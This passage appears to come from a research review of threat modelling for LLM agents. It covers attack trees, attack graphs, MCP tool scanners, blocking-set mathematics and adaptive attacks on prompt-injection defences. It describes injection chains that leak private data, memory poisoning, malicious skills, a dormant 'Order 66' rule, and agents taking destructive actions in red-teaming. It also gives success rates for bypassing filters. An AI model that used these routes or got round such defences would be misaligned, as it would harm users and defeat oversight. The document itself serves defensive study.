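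Thirteen of the fifteen main branches across the three trees score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session, at 5.9, and flooding the system with prompts, at 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores are similar because they chose attacks that are easy to reach over a network and assumed no defences at the start. They also acknowledge that CVSS cannot directly represent behaviour such as endless loops between tools, which pushes different attacks towards similar scores. They therefore use the scores mainly to compare defences.

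### Comparing sets of defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four sets of defences against prompt injection and four against orchestration errors, in which an attacker tampers with the assistant's sequence of tasks. They rated the cost of each defence from 1 to 4.

| Defences | Prompt injection | Cost levels | Orchestration errors | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Main footholds only | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
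| All footholds | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Attack stage only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Both stages | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

For prompt injection, the first set of defences protects only users' computers, so the attacker switches to the next easiest foothold. Protecting all five footholds is much more effective. Defences at the attack stage include cleaning input text and separating instructions from data. The last set protects every foothold and also requires a person to approve high-impact actions, but it scores no better than protecting the footholds alone.

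That last result comes from the scoring rule, which takes the lower of the two stages' exploitability values. Both are 1.62, so the score does not change, even though an attacker would still have to get past the second barrier. Nagaraja and Bahsi recognise that human approval may be worth having anyway.

The cost levels cannot show which set offers the best value, because each range runs from the cheapest control in a set to the most expensive and does not give the total cost. Protecting all the footholds is rated 2–3 and the first set is rated 3, even though protecting all the footholds includes the first set's control and adds several others.

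A more serious problem is that Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree requires the attacker to gain one of the five footholds before any prompt injection, even an indirect one through a translator or knowledge base. Greshake and colleagues showed that indirect injection is dangerous because an attacker can plant text without any access to the system. If a poisoned knowledge base needs none of the five footholds, protecting them leaves that route at 3.89, and the score stays at 7.5 instead of falling to 5.3. Defences at the attack stage would then matter more than the comparison suggests.

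The scoring can also rate an attack as harder when the attacker gains options, which should never happen in a coherent tree. The complexity of the attack stage depends on whether most of its footholds have low or high complexity, and a tie counts as high. Four of the five footholds for prompt injection have low complexity. If an analyst added three high-complexity footholds and removed none, the result would be a tie. The exploitability of the attack stage would drop to 2.22, and the overall score would drop from 7.5 to 5.9.

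### How much the scores depend on judgement

In a companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi used a different method to score the same healthcare assistant. They rated likelihood and impact by judgement, each from 1 to 5, and multiplied the two to get the risk. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness had the highest risk, at 20, with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5.

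The two papers rank some attacks in opposite orders, even though the same researchers assessed the same system and goal. In the companion paper, intercepting the web session has a likelihood of 3, while tampering with the model has 2 to 3 because it requires access to the model's files or training process. Under CVSS, tampering with the model has the maximum exploitability of 3.89, and interception has 2.22. An owner would therefore prioritise defences against these two attacks differently depending on which paper they followed.

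Using CVSS still requires judgment, even though the factors for each vulnerability come from a public database. An analyst has to decide which vulnerability resembles a step that nobody has carried out on this system, and how far a control changes that vulnerability's factors. Experts also disagree about the factors. In a survey described in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 196 professional CVSS users rated common types of vulnerability inconsistently. Two of the factors they disagreed on, the attacker's proximity and the need for user involvement, appear in the exploitability formula.

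Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihoods rest on expert judgement. They use only three levels to limit false precision, and record a rating for every step so that others can check and dispute it. Neither team reports asking independent analysts to draw or score the same tree, so there is no measure of how much the results would vary between analysts.

### Evidence from live attacks

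Neither team attacked the system it had analysed. Van hamme and colleagues propose using results from attack tests to improve their ratings, and Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion paper leaves a review by medical and security experts to future work. But other researchers have attacked OpenClaw, and their results offer a partial check on MATRA.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, connected a live copy of OpenClaw to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. They tested twelve harmful outcomes with four models and counted a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. With nothing planted in the agent's files, the harmful action succeeded in 10.0% to 36.7% of cases, depending on the model. Planting false memories, false instructions about the agent's role, or harmful skills beforehand raised the average success rate from 24.6% to between 64%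 and 74%.

These figures broadly support a High rating for manipulation of the model, but a single rating hides large differences between models. With false memories planted, the attacks succeeded 89.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Van hamme and colleagues say that their agent uses Claude but don't name the version.

The results also cast doubt on MATRA's Moderate impact rating for poisoned memory. MATRA treats it as a final harm, the only one of the nine rated Moderate. False entries in memory had the highest average success rate of the three methods, 74.4%, partly because they made unauthorised payments look routine. Poisoned memory may be more dangerous as a way to cause the other harms than as a harm in itself.

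In a red-teaming study also titled *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents with email and shell access misbehave. The agents disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and exhausted their own resources, the same broad kinds of harm as in the three database scenarios. One agent disabled its own email client after being asked to keep something confidential. Some other attempts failed. The study shows that such harms can occur, but it was not designed to measure how often they do.

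Reports from OpenClaw users give some support to the case for layered controls. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected 543 suggestions for safer use from Reddit comments and concluded that a secure deployment needs several kinds of defence. These suggestions are opinions too, but they come from people who run the software.

The live attacks also exposed a gap in MATRA's trees. Van hamme and colleagues concede that the trees can include only what the analyst already knows or the catalogues already list, but argue that the structure makes gaps easy to locate when a new technique appears. In all their trees for deliberate attacks, the attacker must manipulate the model. Wang, Tu and colleagues instead installed skills containing programs that ran directly on the computer, without the model inspecting the code. Even with the best defence they tried on Claude Sonnet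 4.5, these attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time. An analyst could not add this route to the trees as another way to manipulate the model, because the harmful program can work without doing so.

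## Can software find the combinations in a real set of tools?

Software can find a dangerous combination in a set of tools if someone has already described that kind of combination and labelled the tools correctly. Some programs derive whole attack paths from facts and rules. Others label each tool, for example as a reader of private data, and warn when an agent's tools together have a dangerous combination of labels.

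### Attack graphs and MulVAL

An analyst who draws an attack tree by hand, as the teams in the OpenClaw and healthcare studies did, has to think of every path. To make an attack graph, the analyst instead supplies facts about a system and general rules about what attackers can do, and a program works out the paths.

MulVAL, an open-source tool from 2005 for analysing computer networks, works this way. It uses Datalog, the language of if-then rules that Spera translated capability hypergraphs into. A fact might be that a particular web server has a specific known flaw. A rule might be that if a user owns a file on a machine, and the machine lets owners edit their files, then the user can edit the file. The rule has variables in place of names, so it covers every user, file and machine. When the company adds a machine, the analyst adds facts about it and runs the program again.

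The program applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions, which computes a closure. It can also print a trace of the facts and rules behind each conclusion, as *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains. This trace is the attack graph. The rules work like AND and OR gates, as in a capability hypergraph, so an analyst can expand the graph into minimal combinations of facts.

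MulVAL has to be given its facts and rules. According to *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), the facts typically come from vulnerability scanners and lists of system settings, and experts write the rules. There was no comparable source of facts or rules for AI agents.

### What ATAG derived

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several agents pass work to one another. Its facts describe which agent takes the user's request, which produces the final output, which agents exchange data, and which communicate with the internet or a mail server. Other facts record the language model behind each agent, the attacks that work on that model, and any missing safeguard, such as a step that cleans input text.

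The team found no standard catalogue of vulnerabilities in language models, so it started one. The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions. The records came from three research papers and the team's own attacks. ATAG looks up each agent's model in the database and turns the matching records into facts.

The first test application plans trips with three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. ATAG derived an attack in three steps:

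1. The agent that reads the user's request is open to prompt injection, because its model is vulnerable to malicious links and nothing cleans its input.
2. The research agent receives the first agent's output and has internet access, so the injection can make it fetch an attacker's web page.
3. The itinerary agent receives the research and writes the final plan, so it can send the traveller to a place the attacker chose.

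The second application answers email. An orchestrator assigns work to four other agents, which fetch messages, categorise them, set priorities and draft replies. ATAG's graph contains both leaks from the team's attack. In the first, a hostile email made the categoriser reveal its standing instructions, which the drafter then sent to the attacker. In the second, another email got the drafter to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send back details of them.

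Gandhi and colleagues call ATAG semi-automated. The program looks up vulnerabilities, derives the graph and lists the paths through it. People still write the rules, and the paper describes no program that extracts the agents and their connections from an application's code. The three rules for the trip planner and six for the email responder were based on attacks the team had already demonstrated. The case studies therefore show that ATAG can reproduce known attacks, but not that it can discover new ones.

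Some of the rules are also too strict. The rule for data theft applies only if an attacker can already make the drafter leak instructions. If a developer fixed that leak, the theft would disappear from the graph, but an attacker might still steal the data by guessing how the system works and sending only the second email. Every path in the graph also begins with an injection into the agent that takes the user's request, although the hostile text arrives by email. Cleaning the user's requests would therefore remove every path from the graph but leave the emails unchecked. Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare tree had a similar fault, because it required a foothold that indirect injection does not need.

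Missing facts can hide attacks too. The published facts for the email responder omit the categoriser's model, and without that fact the rules cannot derive either leak. The team presumably ran the program on a fuller file, since its graph shows both leaks. A developer who left out the same fact would see no data theft and get no warning. A model too new to be in the database would also look safe.

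ATAG's biggest limitation for finding dangerous permissions is that its rules don't use most of them. It has a type of fact for the tools each agent can use, but no published rule uses it. A single fact about the mail server covers both searching the mailbox and sending replies, so the owner cannot tell from the graph which of the two to remove.

Researchers are trying to automate rule writing. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* converts written reports of attacks into Datalog-style rules. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) leaves measuring the accuracy of generated MulVAL rules to future work.

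### Scanners that label tools

A simpler program can check permissions directly. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, released a preview of "toxic flow analysis" in July 2025 as part of its scanner, MCP-scan. The scanner finds the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers installed on a user's computer, works out relevant properties of their tools, and looks for sequences of tool calls that could cause harm. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two such "toxic flows":

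- a data leak needs a tool that reads untrusted content, a tool that reads private data, and a tool that can send information to an attacker;
- destruction needs a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that can do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money.

One tool can fill several of these roles. The data leak pattern is the lethal trifecta, and the second pattern covers some harms that Willison's rule left out. Neither pattern covers the heavy database query in Van hamme and colleagues' analysis, and the Rule of Two doesn't cover it either.

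A scanner can check for a fixed pattern such as the data leak by reading through an agent's list of tools once, because the leak is possible exactly when each of the three labels appears on at least one tool. Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent means considering every possible combination of its tools, but this is unnecessary for a fixed pattern. The hard part is labeling the tools correctly, and the announcement gives no error rates.

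### Counting risky tools on public servers

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured labelling errors. They collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from three public directories. A language model read each tool's description and input format and assigned the tool up to three labels, for reading outside content, reading private data and sending text out. Three reviewers checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. The team then ran the tools in Cursor, an AI code editor, to check whether they had these capabilities.

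The model's precision is the share of its labels that the reviewers accepted, and its recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that it had found. Both figures below are for labels based on descriptions:

| Label | Tools confirmed by running them | Share of all tools | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside content | 487 | 4.0% | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
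| Sends text out | 190 | 1.6% | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 8.7% | 85.5% | 98.0% |

The recall figures are probably too high, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before they decided. A combination of tools is also more likely to contain a labelling error than a single tool is. If the errors are independent, three tools with one label each are all labelled correctly only about 60% of the time (0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811). The model still did far better than the text-searching skill scanner in *When Safe Skills Collide*, most of whose matches were false alarms.

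Before running anything, Zhao and colleagues marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky, over five times as many as they confirmed. Wrong labels explain only a small part of the difference. About 30% of the servers needed accounts the team could not easily get, and others needed complex software or did not run reliably. The 8.7% is therefore better understood as a minimum.

At least one confirmed tool appeared on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two had all three capabilities. The combination could still be common in practice, because users connect several servers at once. In a post on how servers label their own tools, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes risk as a property of the session, not of any single server. Zhao and colleagues counted available servers, so their figures can't show how many people have the full combination installed.

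The totals also depend heavily on definitions. Zhao and colleagues count a tool as outbound if it can send or publish arbitrary text. Willison's broader definition includes any web request. Under his definition, a tool that fetches any page the agent requests can both bring in untrusted input and send data out, so combining it with a tool that reads private data completes the trifecta. Many more servers might then have all three capabilities.

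Other studies use broader definitions and get much higher figures. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) cite Stein's count of 177,436 tools. The share that could change something in their environment rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In *Les Dissonances*, Li and Liao (2025) tested 66 tools from two popular collections for building agents and found that 75% were vulnerable to attacks in which one tool hijacks the agent's task and steals or corrupts other tools' data.

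### Where the labels come from

A scanner that reads tool descriptions relies on what the developer wrote. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38* that descriptions are free text and that the protocol does not validate them.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. It found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and another 2,170 (11.3%) had no description. The most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Such errors lead a scanner to give false alarms.

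Descriptions that leave something out are more dangerous. In 24.8% of the mismatches, the main problem was an undeclared side effect, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that searches local files but also uploads the search terms to a remote server. A scanner that relied on the description would not label this tool as outbound, so it could miss a complete data leak.

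Shi and colleagues also used a language model to make the comparison, and report that it found 97.46% of mismatches. That figure comes from a sample in which the model had flagged half the tools, although it flagged only about 11% of all the tools with descriptions. Reviewers found five mismatches among 200 unflagged tools. At that rate, the model would have missed about 380 mismatches in the full collection and found about 83% of them. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the true number of mismatches is probably higher than 1,907.

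The team also tested Snyk's Agent Scan, the successor to MCP-scan, on 197 real tools with confirmed mismatches, and it gave warnings of at least medium severity for 50. Agent Scan flagged 5 of 40 artificial examples of undeclared data leaks, while Bandit, an ordinary scanner for Python code, flagged 31. The result suggests that reading the code can reveal leaks that a tool's description omits, although neither program was designed to find mismatches.

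Code scanners can also miss vulnerable servers. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that labels tools from their code. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, it caught both of those written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not analyse properly. Running the servers in a sandbox caught all nine. But a test run shows only what a tool did on that occasion, and many of Zhao and colleagues' servers could not be run.

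Developers can also label their own tools. The protocol has four optional labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. None covers whether a tool reads private data, so they cannot identify the trifecta. GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted labels for trust and sensitivity, which were still under discussion in March 2026. The maintainers warn that a server falsely labelled read-only can still delete files, and they recommend network controls or sandboxing wherever the owner needs a guarantee.

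Even a correct label can go out of date. Invariant Labs' scanner warns users when a tool's description changes, because a developer may have replaced a harmless tool with a malicious one. If the developer changes only the code, this check won't detect it.

### From a possible combination to a working attack

A complete set of labels shows that an attack is structurally possible. To find out whether such attacks work, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three popular tools, nine of which combined tools from different servers. They planted an injection in content that the first tool would read and ran each chain ten times, with Cursor set to act without asking for approval. Nine chains leaked private data at least once, but the attack succeeded in only 36 of the 100 trials. The chain that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for creating folders in a music collection.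 The team suggests that models are less likely to follow an injection that links such unrelated tools.

The team then tried one chain with different models and client programs, using three fixed injections. The chain fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email.

| Model | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 of 15 (60%) |
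| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 (16%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 (15%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 |

A scanner would give the same warning in every row, because the tools are the same. The client program also mattered: 9 of GPT-4.1's 12 failures to resist came in a single client, Codex. The zeros for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet show only that these three injections did not work, and no number of failed attempts can prove that the combination is safe with those models.

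A possible attack can also fail because the user refuses permission. Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, built a malicious weather server that got Claude to look up a bank balance through a separate banking server and send it to an outside website. The weather server supplied the hostile instructions and the means of sending the data out, and the banking server supplied the private data. Claude's desktop program asked for permission at each step, and the attack worked because the user, who was one of the researchers, agreed every time. But many users turn such requests off. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent act with full automatic approval.

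## Which capabilities must be removed to block every path?

To block every path, an owner must remove at least one capability from each minimal combination. The removed capabilities form a blocking set, and mathematicians call the task of choosing one the hitting-set problem.

### Choosing a member of every combination

Meta's Rule of Two is small enough to work through by hand. Each of its four minimal combinations consists of untrusted input, one type of access (private data or a sensitive system) and one type of action (external communication or a state change). There are three minimal blocking sets:

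- untrusted input alone;
- private data and sensitive systems together;
- external communication and state changes together.

Removing the agent's access to private data and external communication would block three of the four combinations, but a stranger could still use the agent to change a sensitive system.

There are normally several minimal blocking sets to choose from. Mittal and Thakkar (2026) studied the same problem for cryptographic protocols in *Trust a Few*. For each attack, there is a set of assumptions that would each rule it out, such as a key staying secret, and the designer needs at least one from every set. They proved that the minimal solution is unique exactly when every minimal attack has only one assumption that stops it. For agents, this means an owner has a choice whenever a minimal combination has two or more members.

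Mittal and Thakkar also describe a way to find blocking sets without listing every attack first. A program proposes a set of assumptions, and a protocol checker looks for an attack that still works. If the checker finds one, the program adds it to a list of attacks and proposes a new set. They used this method to find every minimal solution for 18 security goals across ten protocols. These solutions may not block attacks that the checker cannot find.

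### The smallest blocking set is hard to find

Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, connected hitting sets to attacks on computer networks. In their attack graphs, each node is a state of the network and each arrow is an attacker's action that changes the state. A successful attack is a path from the starting state to the attacker's goal. They call a set of actions critical if every successful attack uses at least one of them, so a critical set is a blocking set.

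In one example, a network has two servers, and an attacker with four types of action wants full control of the one that runs a database. The attacker can succeed without an exploit against a remote-login service but needs the other three types of action. Removing any one of those three therefore protects the server.

Checking a proposed set of defences is easy. A program deletes the arrows that the defences rule out, then tests whether the attacker can still reach the goal. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

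Finding the smallest critical set is much harder. Jha and colleagues had already proved that deciding whether a critical set of a given size exists is NP-complete, and their 2002 paper showed that the problem is equivalent to the hitting-set problem. Any collection of sets can be represented as an attack graph with one path per set, where the actions on each path are that set's members. A group of actions is then critical exactly when it contains at least one member of every set.

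For example, if the sets are {*s*₁, *s*₂}, {*s*₂, *s*₃} and {*s*₂}, then {*s*₁, *s*₂} is critical, but the smallest critical set is {*s*₂}, which hits all three by itself.

Jha and colleagues also give a greedy method, which repeatedly chooses the action that appears in the most sets not yet hit. The result may not be the smallest, but it is at most *H*(*d*) times as large, where *d* is the greatest number of sets that any one action appears in and

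*H*(*d*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*.

If no action appears in more than ten sets, the greedy answer is at most about 2.9 times the size of the smallest one. If an action can appear in up to a million sets, the limit rises to about 14 times. Even a modest graph can have actions that appear in very many sets, because the number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

The greedy method uses the number of sets that contain each action. Jha and colleagues state without proof that this number can be computed quickly if the graph has no cycles and no path uses an action twice. However, the obvious fast calculation counts paths, and two paths that use the same actions in a different order represent only one set. Counting paths still gives a guarantee of the same form, but *d* is then the number of paths, which may be larger than the number of sets.

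One defence often blocks several actions. Jha and colleagues suggest choosing a small set of actions to block, then a small set of defences that block them. Taking these steps separately can miss the smallest set of defences. Suppose the minimal combinations are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}. The first step might choose *a* and *b*, which need one defence each, even if a single defence would stop both *c* and *d*. An agent's owner should therefore compare controls as well as capabilities. Disconnecting a machine from the network, for example, closes many paths at once.

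*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studies how to contain a fault that has spread between agents. It finds that the minimum-weight cut is hard even to approximate in general, but easy to compute when each control acts at one point and the controls at each point are nested. This difficulty may not matter for a single agent, because with twenty capabilities a computer can test all of the million or so possible blocking sets.

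### Matsuoka's three routes

Satoshi Matsuoka, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, published *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* in August 2026. The paper derives blocking sets for a scenario in which many agents carry the same dormant malicious rule and a later message activates it, causing them to destroy data on a large scale. It calls this scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own leaders.

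The derivation uses ten conditions. The first six are common to every version of the attack, and the other four concern how it reaches many agents:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | A malicious rule is present in the agent's model, memory or settings |
| D | The rule lasts until the attacker needs it |
| T | Something the agent reads activates the rule |
| A | The surrounding software lets the agent carry out a harmful action |
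| W | Something valuable is within reach of that action |
| U | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage |
| R_I | Many agents receive the rule in a shared model or extension |
| R_S | Many agents acquire the rule after release, for example from shared memory |
| R_T | The activating message reaches many agents |
| R_P | Agents pass the rule or the message to one another |

Let *C* stand for all six common conditions together, and let ∧ mean "and". The three routes are:

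- *C* ∧ R_I ∧ R_T, in which the rule arrives with the software;
- *C* ∧ R_S ∧ R_T, in which an attacker plants the rule later;
- *C* ∧ R_P, in which the attack spreads from agent to agent.

The harm occurs if any one route is complete. Matsuoka derives eight minimal blocking sets: each of the six common conditions alone, {R_T, R_P}, and {R_I, R_S, R_P}. The next table shows which member blocks each route:

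| Blocking set | Rule arrives with the software | Rule planted later | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one common condition | That condition | That condition | That condition |
| {R_T, R_P} | R_T | R_T | R_P |
| {R_I, R_S, R_P} | R_I | R_S | R_P |

Every route has an entry in every row, so all of these sets block the harm. The two larger sets are also minimal. Dropping R_P from either one reopens the spread between agents. Dropping R_T from the first set reopens the other two routes, and dropping R_I or R_S from the second reopens one of those two.

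The list also includes every minimal blocking set. A minimal blocking set that contains a common condition contains nothing else. One without a common condition must contain R_P, because the third route has no other condition outside *C*. It must also contain either R_T or both R_I and R_S to block the first two routes.

An organisation that only scans models before installing them addresses R_I but leaves two routes open. Blocking only the activating messages does not stop the spread between agents. MATRA's isolated container failed for a similar reason, since it closed only one of the ways data could leave.

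The derivation assumes that these three routes are the only ones. The single-member blocking sets depend less on this assumption. For example, preventing harmful actions would still block a fourth route that also required one, but removing {R_T, R_P} might not.

The harm analyzed here is destruction across many agents, so the blocking sets do not necessarily protect any single agent. For example, an owner who prevents U by keeping protected backups may still lose data when the first agent acts, but the backups prevent that loss from becoming permanent or widespread.

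### Which cuts can an owner enforce?

A blocking set is useful only if the owner can remove its members. Matsuoka points out that some mathematically valid cuts depend on judgements that may be wrong. The owner would have to establish that no malicious rule exists anywhere in the model, its memory or its settings to eliminate I, and recognise every message that could activate one to eliminate T.

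By contrast, the owner can limit A with a separate program that checks each requested action against fixed rules, without having to determine why the model requested it. For example, if the operating system provides no network connection, the model cannot send data over one, whatever text it has read. Read-only storage limits W, and backups that the agent cannot change help limit U.

Matsuoka states formally that taking permissions away from an agent can't add to the actions it can carry out, provided that an independent program checks every action. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation. A list of permissions in the agent's own instructions does not meet it, and neither does a settings file that the agent can edit.

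*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a restriction that fails this test. The paper defines 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials, and examines which ones several coding agents could bring about. One agent, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that restricts its ordinary file-editing tool but keeps the shell. OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in its normal Build mode. The restriction removed one way to edit files, but OpenCode could still edit them through the shell or by calling on other agents.

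Outside enforcement also depends on narrow enough rules. If the accountant's mail server accepts only approved recipients, injected text cannot make the agent send client files to a stranger, but it might still make the agent send one client's records to another approved client without breaking the server's rule.

The reach conditions are harder to enforce than they look in the formulas. Matsuoka says that fixed controls, such as verified releases for R_I and isolated message channels for R_T, can cut both reach sets. But a digital signature on a model shows who released it, not whether it contains a malicious rule, and Matsuoka lists the original developer among those who could insert one. An owner can reliably cut R_T by closing a channel, but an email assistant has to read email, so its owner can't close that channel. If the owner filters the messages instead, the cut again depends on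 recognising malicious text.

Two controls may also fail together. If an agent's credentials allow it to delete both the company's files and the backups, one permission helps to satisfy both A and U, so the backups should not count as a second line of defence. Matsuoka therefore recommends separate credentials for backups and at least one copy kept offline or under separate administration.

The paper applies the model to four hypothetical deployments:

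| Deployment | Routes to large-scale harm | Remaining damage |
|---|---|---|
| Local chat model with no tools | None | Misleading text, or disclosure by the user |
| Isolated agent with tools and a restorable workspace | None | Loss of files in the workspace until the owner restores it |
| Networked agents with shared memory, broad tools and no separate recovery system | All three | Destruction and reinfection across the network |
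| Networked agents with strict outside controls | None | Isolated failures |

In the last deployment, outside controls block each route at two or more points, so one control could fail without opening the route. These results follow from the controls Matsuoka assumed, and the paper reports no new experiments. It proposes testing the results by making one control absolute, then having people try to get around it with the agent's remaining tools.

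### Evidence for each step is not evidence for the path

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of the attack separately, from laboratory demonstrations to confirmed incidents. Under the paper's evidence rule, these grades cannot be combined into a grade for the whole path. Demonstrating each step shows only that each one is possible. Showing that the complete attack has happened would require a real case that goes through every step, with good evidence of what caused what.

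Two incidents from 2025 show why the rule is needed. In July an attacker put a destructive instruction for an AI agent into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer coding extension, but a syntax error prevented it from running. In November a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread rapidly through software packages, carrying code that could wipe a user's home directory. Together these incidents do not show a destructive worm spreading through AI agents, because the worm was conventional software and did not need a language model to spread.

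Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. This finding covers only the sources reviewed and does not show that the attack is impossible.

If one experiment activates a malicious rule in 90% of trials and another spreads text between agents in 60%, multiplying the two rates gives 54%. That figure would mean little if the experiments used different models, permissions and targets. Matsuoka therefore treats the conditions as true or false and gives no overall probability.

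This affects how much an owner should be willing to give up to prevent the attack, but not the derivation of the blocking sets, which shows what would stop the attack if it were possible.

### The cost in lost usefulness

Removing the smallest set of capabilities that blocks every path can make an agent less useful than removing a larger set would. Under the Rule of Two, removing untrusted input is enough, but an assistant that answers enquiries from strangers cannot do its job without that input. The owner might lose less by removing two other capabilities.

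Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, include this cost in the hitting-set problem. The attacks they consider have three stages: the agent saves text that an attacker has influenced, the saved text later returns to the model's context, and the agent then takes a high-risk action. Preventing each stage has a cost in lost usefulness. The aim is to choose a set of cuts *S* that

minimises the sum of cost(*c*) over all cuts *c* in *S*,

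subject to *S* containing at least one stage of every dangerous chain. If every cut costs the same, this is the ordinary problem of finding the smallest blocking set.

Zha and Wang assign a fixed cut to each type of stored or incoming text instead of trying to solve this problem directly. The problem is NP-hard in general, and they acknowledge that there may be infinitely many dangerous chains, so a designer may be unable to list them all in advance. Under their cuts, for example, the agent can never rewrite its core settings while it is running. It can read a web page or an email from a stranger, but the surrounding software then blocks high-risk actions or requires a further check.

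A fixed cut does not depend on a complete list of attack chains if every possible chain has to pass through it. Blocking all high-risk actions after the agent reads untrusted text stops even unlisted chains, as long as they end in one of those actions. The designer still has to identify every high-risk action and make sure the software checks all of them. Zha and Wang list this checking, called complete mediation, among their assumptions.

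*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes an "over-block rate" to measure part of the usefulness an agent loses when its owner removes tools. The rate is the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the agent never received a tool it legitimately needed. If the rate is low and the agent has few risky tools, that would suggest the owner removed the right ones.

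Chen and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, could produce 552 of their 599 outcomes in its ordinary modes but only 76 in its Plan mode, which removes the shell. Unlike OpenCode's restriction, this one removed most of what the agent could do, including many things a programmer might want.

More selective controls can disrupt less work. In 54 test runs by Zhan and colleagues, stopping everything downstream of a fault preserved a median of 38% of the unaffected work at risk, while a cut chosen to limit disruption preserved a median of 100%. They assumed that the faults would not adapt to evade the controls.

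A control's inconvenience also affects security, because owners may disable the control or grant so many exceptions that it no longer blocks anything. Matsuoka cites a study in which sandboxing completely stopped a worm that spread between OpenClaw agents. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations examined in that study had the sandbox switched on.

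## Do the results hold when the attacker adapts?

A structural result shows that an agent cannot cause a harm without a certain capability, and it holds against any attacker. If the accountant's assistant has no way to open the client files, no email can make it send them to a stranger. A numerical result gives the probability of a step, such as a 1% chance that the assistant obeys an injected instruction, and it holds only against the attackers in the test. An adaptive attacker, who observes the defences or earlier results and changes the attack accordingly, may raise that probability.

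Probabilities multiply at an AND gate, so if the assistant is certain to be able to read the files and send mail, the theft is as likely as the injection. If better attacks raise the injection rate from 1% to 95%, the risk of theft rises 95-fold. A measured rate of zero is especially misleading because it makes the whole product zero, so a dangerous combination looks harmless.

Listing minimal combinations avoids this problem because the analyst only has to decide whether each step is possible. Marking injection as possible already allows for the most successful attacker, so a better injection can't make the answer worse. The drawback is that the list includes combinations attackers may rarely manage to exploit. The method also loses its protection if the analyst marks injection as impossible based on a test, because the list then depends on a numerical result even though it contains no numbers.

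### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about adaptation. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these were near zero. Developers had usually tested such defences on fixed collections of known attacks, or with automated searches that were not designed to beat the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them a large computing budget.

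Ten of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | What it relies on | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking which text is trusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | Above 90% |
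| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Comparing two runs of the agent | 76% to 95% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test of the incoming text | Bypassed in every case |

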